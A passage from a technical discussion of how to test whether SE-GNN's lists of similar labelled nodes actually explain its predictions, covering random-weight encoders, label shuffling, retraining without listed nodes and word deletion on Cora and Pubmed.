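One test, used by Hanawa and colleagues, is to replace the encoder's weights with random ones and retrieve the nodes again. If the ranking hardly changes, training had little to do with the choice of nodes. A list attached to an ordinary network would then reveal nothing about what the network learned. In SE-GNN, the list would still be the basis of the vote, but it would reflect the raw words and citations more than any learned notion of topic. The comparison should cover the ranking of all labelled nodes, because overlap between the top $K$ can mislead. Two random lists of 25 from Cora's 140 labelled papers share 4.5 papers on average, while two random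 lists of 50 from Pubmed's 60 share nearly 42.

Shuffling the labels tests different things depending on whether one retrains the encoder. If one keeps the encoder fixed and shuffles the labels among the nodes in the retrieval set, SE-GNN retrieves the same papers but its predictions change. An ordinary network's predictions stay the same, which shows that a list of similar nodes presented alongside them plays no part in them. Training a new encoder on shuffled labels shows how much the retrieval depends on the classes. If the new encoder still retrieves much the same papers, the retrieval comes from the contrastive losses and the graph itself. Those papers may well be similar to the target, but their similarity has little to do with what distinguishes the topics.

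The third check is to retrain without the labels of the listed nodes, which measures their effect on training as well as their votes. One comparison removes the same nodes from the retrieval set without retraining. This gives the effect of their votes, and the remainder is the effect through training. A second comparison retrains without an equal number of randomly chosen labels from the same classes, to show how much harm any such loss would do. On Cora that harm could be large, because removing five labels from one topic takes away a quarter of its training papers. Each version also needs several runs, since SE-GNN's results vary even with fixed random seeds. If removing the listed nodes does no more harm than removing random ones, the list still shows which examples the model used, but the model did not depend on them more than on others from the same classes.

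Only the last of the four checks can show which trait mattered. It changes the traits that the target shares with its nearest labelled nodes. Moving the lender's well-paid northern applicant to a southern postcode doesn't change the income encoder's list but replaces the postcode encoder's list entirely. For a paper on reinforcement learning, one could delete the word "reward", recompute the scores, and see how the gap between the predicted class and the others changes. The gap matters because a word that raises the similarity to every labelled paper equally has no effect on the vote. Deleting equally common words that the papers don't share gives a baseline.

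Words that occur together, such as "policy" and "reward", need to be deleted together. When only one is missing, the other may make up for the loss, making both look unimportant. Deleting many words can also produce a paper unlike any the encoder was trained on, and the paper's scores might change for that reason alone. SE-GNN trains with a fifth of its feature values hidden, so deleting a few words should be fairly safe.
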